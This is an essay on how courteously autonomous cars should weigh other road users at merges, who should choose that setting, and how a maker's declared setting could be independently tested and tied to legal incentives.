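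In simulations of Sun and colleagues' planner, the courteous car merged ahead of a driver at one speed but behind a driver going about 6% faster. A person who knew this could speed up slightly to keep the place in front. The experiments could not have revealed such behaviour, because they assume that the human driver only responds to the car and never tries to influence it. Most of the other simulations could not reveal it either, because their human drivers follow fixed models.

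Liu and colleagues mention earlier research in which attackers exploited the prosocial tendencies of automated cars' controllers, and a defence based on min-max design. A min-max controller chooses the action whose worst possible outcome is least bad, which limits what an attacker can gain. But because it guards against the worst from every driver, it will probably be less courteous to the many who mean no harm.

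Other defences preserve more of the car's courtesy. The car could refuse to yield often enough to keep q below 83%, but every refusal to a driver who has already closed the gap is a near-collision. It could calculate the other driver's inconvenience from their speed before they noticed the car, so that speeding up gains them nothing. Or it could estimate other drivers' social orientation during the encounter, as Schwarting and colleagues did, and give less weight to those who keep acting aggressively. But that estimate changes from second to second and can misclassify someone stuck in slow traffic as an altruist, so the car would sometimes penalise the wrong driver.

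It is unclear how much people would exploit courteous cars on real roads. Waymo made its cars more assertive because passive ones disrupted traffic, but did not say that people had been taking advantage of them. A developer could find out by running the same fleet at two settings in the same city and counting how often other drivers close the gap. If the count rose over several months at the more courteous setting but not at the other, people would be learning to exploit it.

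## Who should choose the setting, and how could it be checked?

Who has the authority to choose a car's explicit courtesy setting is a separate question from whether the car follows it, though the two are easy to confuse. Cars might not follow a sensible setting chosen by a parliament, and a maker could build a car that follows its setting exactly even though nobody outside the company agreed to that setting.

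### Makers and passengers

In most cars the maker chooses the setting, if anyone does. *How Driverless Cars Think*, a 2018 letter in Issues in Science and Technology by two philosophers at Carnegie Mellon University, argues that developers can't avoid such choices. Driving as safely as possible can mean breaking the law, for example when the surrounding cars are all speeding, and the technology doesn't determine whether safety or obeying the law comes first. The maker is well placed to decide because it knows what its policy can do and can correct a bad setting across the whole fleet with one update. But its customers are the people in the car, not the driver who has to brake at the merge.

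Passengers know things the maker doesn't. *Human decision-making biases in the moral dilemmas of autonomous vehicles* (2019) lists everyday questions for future research, such as how aggressive a car may be in heavy traffic and whether it should hurry for a passenger who is seriously ill or about to miss a connection. Drivers already make these decisions themselves, so it seems odd to deny passengers the same choice.

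The objection is that a passenger's choice can harm other people. In the earlier merge, the ramp and lane passengers get 10 and 4 if the ramp car goes first, and 7 and 9 if it yields. A ramp passenger who thinks only of this trip picks a setting that goes first, and gains 3. But the same passenger will be in the lane on another day, and will lose 5 when the ramp car goes first. Over one merge in each position, everybody gets 14 if all cars go first and 16 if all cars yield. Nobody can reach 16 alone, because a passenger whose car yields while others go first gets only 11, from 7 on the ramp and 4 in the lane. If each passenger chooses separately, they can all end up with a setting that none of them would have picked for everyone.

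### Tesla's speed profiles

Tesla already lets drivers choose the setting. In October 2025 it added a slow profile called Sloth to its supervised Full Self-Driving system, and about a week later it added a faster one called Mad Max. In release notes quoted by Electrek, Tesla describes Mad Max as having "higher speeds and more frequent lane changes" than an existing profile, Hurry. The system sets the speed based on the profile, the speed limit and the surrounding traffic, according to release notes in The Autopian.

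These descriptions cover what the person in the car will notice, but not how much room the car leaves when it changes lanes in front of another driver. They also describe each profile only by comparing it with another, so no outsider could test whether a car set to Mad Max behaves as described.

Claims Journal's *Agency Questions Tesla About ‘Mad Max’ Driver Assistance Mode* (2025) reports that NHTSA, the American regulator, asked Tesla for more information and said that "the human behind the wheel is fully responsible for driving the vehicle". NHTSA had opened an investigation that month into 2.9 million Teslas, after 58 reports of traffic violations that included 14 crashes and 23 injuries, but those reports concern the system as a whole, not the "Mad Max" profile specifically. OECD's *Tesla's FSD 'Mad Max' Mode Promotes Aggressive, Law-Breaking AI Driving* (2025), from the intergovernmental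 organisation's incident monitor, classed the mode as a hazard, meaning that it could plausibly lead to harm.

NHTSA's answer is reasonable but incomplete. The driver picked the profile and can brake, but Tesla decided how aggressive the most aggressive profile would be. The answer also doesn't apply to a robotaxi, whose passenger isn't driving. In October 2026, NHTSA (2026) began to evaluate a petition alleging that Tesla's robotaxis, which number about 1,000, exceed the speed limit in active school zones with the automated system engaged. The petitioner supplied links to three videos, and the agency has not yet decided whether to grant the petition. If the allegation is true, there is no driver to hold responsible for the choice of speed.

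The Dutch authority instead agreed to cut the maximum speed offset in Teslas from 50% to 10%. Drivers there still choose the offset, but from a much narrower range.

### Regulators and the public

A regulator can get everyone to 16 in the merge example because it can bind all makers at once, but it may choose badly. A UN regulation on automated lane keeping includes two computer models of how a good driver avoids a collision. *Being good (at driving)* (Fraade-Blanar, Favarò and colleagues, 2025) reports that when researchers compared the models with recorded human driving, one generally reacted later than people did and the other earlier.

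In the United States, it isn't clear which regulator should choose the setting. The federal government regulates vehicle design, while states and cities write the rules of the road. A driving policy is part of the vehicle's design, but it makes decisions that human drivers used to make under the rules of the road.

Existing traffic law doesn't settle who should choose the setting either. Nevada requires a driver to signal for at least 300 feet before turning outside business and residential districts, but forbids driving more than 200 feet in a centre turn lane before a left turn, so on one reading a driver can't obey both. Engineers at two companies, Motional and Kontrol, separately translated two Nevada laws, on signalling and yielding, into formal rules. Motional's team followed the purpose of the law and wrote broader and stricter rules, while Kontrol's kept closely to the wording. The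 yielding law doesn't define yielding, so an engineer has to decide whether a car must stay out of the whole intersection or only out of the other car's path. This is a policy choice, and for now each company makes it privately.

The argument for letting the public choose is that nearly everyone is sometimes a driver, sometimes a passenger and sometimes a pedestrian. Fraade-Blanar and colleagues compare this with a thought experiment by the philosopher John Rawls, in which people agree on rules before they know their position in society. Someone who thinks they are equally likely to be in either car at the merge can expect 7 if the ramp car goes first and 8 if it yields. This gives both cars equal weight, which corresponds to an angle of 45 degrees. Rawls himself would have compared how the worst-off person does under each option, which also favours yielding (7 against 4).

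However, people answering a real survey know their position, and some never switch. A person too poor to own a car or hire a robotaxi meets the fleet only from outside. A majority could also approve of treating some people worse, as drivers in Austin treated people who looked homeless. *Goodness behind a wheel* (2026) describes a "hybrid" approach, favoured by some researchers, that combines ordinary people's moral intuitions with expert judgment. This would help protect people whom a majority would treat worse, if the experts could veto a result that breaks equality law.

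The most defensible arrangement is probably for a regulator to set a minimum and a maximum after public consultation, for the maker to choose a default between them, and for the passenger to adjust it within a smaller range. Emergencies would be a separate, logged exception, so that the occasional trip to hospital doesn't justify offering everyone an aggressive profile such as Mad Max.

### What other road users may expect

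A consultation needs a question to put to people, and Fraade-Blanar and colleagues offer one. They define good driving, which they call Drivership, by what road users may expect of each other, and they separate three kinds of expectation:

- *Empirical* expectations are about what drivers will do. Some will speed.
- *Normative* expectations are about what drivers ought to do. They ought to keep to a safe speed.
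- *Furtherance* expectations are about what drivers could do to improve traffic for everyone. After a minor collision on a freeway, for example, both could take the next exit before they stop.

Drivership means meeting society's broadly shared normative expectations, about how drivers should behave, as far as physics and technology allow. This is a useful correction to behavioural cloning, which trains a policy to meet empirical expectations, about how drivers do behave. A cloned policy that rolls through stop signs, as everyone expects drivers to do, still fails to meet the normative expectation that drivers stop.

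Drivership covers both safe and socially aware behaviour. A car must be safe to achieve it, but doesn't have to be courteous. Fraade-Blanar and colleagues also separate discourtesy that carries no risk of injury from the events that matter most to a safety case. A maker could therefore adopt the whole framework and still have a safety case that doesn't cover how courteously its cars merge.

The framework doesn't say who decides what the shared expectation is when people disagree, and it gives no figure for a merge. Four of its seven authors work at Waymo, which has its own interest in how assertive a car may be. Waymo's *Introducing Drivership* (2025) presents the paper as groundwork for further research. The nearest thing to a measurement is a model of surprise, which compares what a car does with what other road users would have predicted. It could detect a sudden cut-in, but it would soon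 stop detecting a car that always pushes in, because other road users would come to expect that.

Driving examiners pass a learner after a short drive because they presume that the learner has common sense about everything the test left out. De Freitas, Censi and colleagues (2021) argue in *From Driverless Dilemmas to More Practical Common-Sense Tests for Automated Vehicles* that testers probably shouldn't presume this of automated vehicles, and should examine common sense as part of testing the rules of the road. They want driving to be safe, predictable, reasonable, uniform, comfortable and explainable. They don't expect every situation to have one right answer, and in a passage quoted by Adi Gaskell they describe "a hierarchy of preferences", much like a rulebook.

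"Uniform" means treating like situations alike. This is a reason to object to a car that stops less readily for some pedestrians, and also to letting passengers choose the setting freely, since the same car would then treat the same merge differently depending on who was inside. But somebody still has to turn "reasonable" into a number before a tester can use it. ISO 39003, the ethics standard for autonomous vehicles, has the same problem. Its principles include showing respect and kindness to other road users, but Fraade-Blanar and colleagues find that they give little practical guidance.

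### Why a declared number is not evidence

Suppose the chooser settles on 35 degrees and the maker declares that its cars run at 35. So far, the maker has only stated what value someone typed in. California's rules on traffic law have a similar weakness, because makers certify that they designed their technology to comply, and technology designed to comply can still fail to do so.

In the Mars game that Slumbers and colleagues ran, the language-model players followed the angles in their prompts only loosely. The player at −15 degrees spent about 3 blocks of time per round on the shared base and the player at 60 degrees spent about 7, so their order matched the angles. But the high survival rate may mean that the players told to be selfish stayed more cooperative than instructed.

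Slumbers and colleagues tested the other possible explanation, the planning meetings, by removing them. Survival fell from 81% to 71%, so the meetings account for some of the cooperation but perhaps not all of it. Any remaining cooperation doesn't prove that the model has a cooperative disposition, because a selfish settler also needs the base and has reason to help maintain it.

The setting also worked less well for some actions than for others. Players could use certain cards to gain points at the base's expense. The −15-degree player used them 60% of the time and the 60-degree player 20%, but the rate didn't fall steadily between those angles. A tester who had checked only spending on the base would have overestimated how well the setting controlled card use.

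A car's angle is built into its training or its planner rather than written in a prompt, so it may work more reliably. But retraining can change how the car behaves at the same angle, and only a test of the finished car would reveal that.

### A declaration that a tester could check

A useful declaration must be specific enough that a stranger could prove it wrong. The table gives an invented example for the merge. For simplicity, it counts only delay, and each second of anyone's delay is worth one point.

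| Part of the declaration | Example |
|---|---|
| Setting | 35 degrees, so a second of another person's delay counts as 0.7 seconds of the passenger's |
| Scenes | The car can merge safely and legally now or wait 9 seconds for the next gap. Merging now delays the cars behind by 9 or 18 seconds in total |
| Tolerated range | 27 to 45 degrees |
| Pass rule | The car waits in at least 188 of 200 runs with 18 seconds of delay to others, and in at most 12 of 200 runs with 9 seconds |
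| Data | Clips of merging by city and type of driver, and what each filter removed |
| Retest | After every update to the policy, with newly drawn runs |

A car that follows the SVO formula waits when the others' delay times tan(θ) is greater than its own delay of 9 seconds. If the others' delay is 18 seconds, it waits when its angle is above about 27 degrees, but if their delay is 9 seconds, it waits only when its angle is above 45 degrees. A car that passes both parts should therefore have an angle between about 27 and 45 degrees. The 25-degree and 40-degree policies, which the SVO questionnaire couldn't distinguish, now get different results because the 25-degree car merges in front of the longer queue and fails.

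The second half of the pass rule fails a car for being too polite, in order to catch self-protection. The two scenes differ only in what happens to other people, so a purely selfish car does the same in both and must fail one of them. A mildly selfish car, at 15 degrees, can still pass if it treats the risk of a crash as equivalent to between about 4 and 7 seconds of delay, so the gap should be wide enough to make that unlikely.

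The numbers 188 and 12 allow for chance. A car whose true rate of waiting in the 18-second scenes is 90% would pass that part about 3% of the time, while one whose true rate is 97% would pass about 99% of the time. The rule scores who goes first and ignores how hard the car brakes. Fraade-Blanar and colleagues warn that when insurers charge for hard braking, drivers may hesitate to brake even to avoid a crash. A pass rule that penalised hard braking could similarly lead a maker to build a car that hesitates to brake.

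The maker shouldn't choose the test runs. It would publish the kind of scene, and an independent tester would draw the details (speeds, weather, types of vehicle) so that nobody can train a car for the specific test. A researcher quoted in Virginia Tech's *Researchers work to create the ultimate driver’s test for automated vehicles* (2026) points out that companies first deploy their cars in safer environments, which makes their records look better, and recommends testing the cars in the situations that ordinary drivers face. The Carnegie Mellon philosophers also want makers to disclose how they link test scenes to the streets where the car will drive.

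Some runs should involve people, because a simulated queue that never reacts would miss how people respond to automated cars. In a study of merging from a ramp, *Towards Human-Centric Evaluation of Interaction-Aware Automated Vehicle Controllers* (2025), one participant called the human-driven cars normal and the automated ones "aggressive, reckless". No participant reported leaving their own behaviour completely unchanged in response, and some sped up to get in front.

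Even after the car has passed its test, the data entry is useful because it shows where the test might not apply. It should count clips of each situation rather than hours of driving, record whether a person or software was driving, and give the share of yielding clips that each filter kept alongside the share of other clips it kept. If 90% of the merging clips come from one city, the next test should take place somewhere else. A claim about treating pedestrians equally would need its own scenes, range and data entry.

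### Why a maker might prefer to say nothing

A company's lawyers would probably advise against publishing any of this. At 35 degrees, a newspaper could report that the company values other people's time at 70% of its customers'. A rival that had never measured its cars would get no such headline, even if they ran at 10 degrees. After an accident, an injured cyclist could quote the declaration as proof that the company knew how its car weighed other people's interests. The company would also be committing itself to the declared range, and would break that commitment if its cars drifted to 25 degrees after an update.

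This objection is sound under present rules, so the rules would have to change. The simplest change is to require a declaration from every maker as a condition of approval or a robotaxi permit. A company would then no longer be at a disadvantage for being candid, and readers would soon learn that every car has such a number.

A second change would discourage makers from skipping tests. Under EU law, courts now presume that a product is defective if its maker withholds evidence. Lawmakers could extend that presumption to makers that skipped a required test of the behaviour that caused the injury.

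The third would reward honesty. If a maker's declaration passed an independent test, a court could refuse to treat it as a ground for punitive damages, unless the maker knew it was false. Injured people would still receive full compensation, so they would lose little. Mcity (2020), the University of Michigan's centre for testing automated vehicles, suggested ranking cars on their performance in its driving competence tests. A regulator could publish a similar ranking for consideration towards others, which could make good results worth advertising.

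Makers could exploit this kind of protection in two ways. A maker could declare a range from 0 to 90 degrees, which hardly any car would fall outside, or it could truthfully declare 5 degrees and build a thoroughly selfish car. Limiting the width of the range would prevent the first, but only a minimum setting would prevent the second, and a regulator would have to set that minimum before offering makers any protection.
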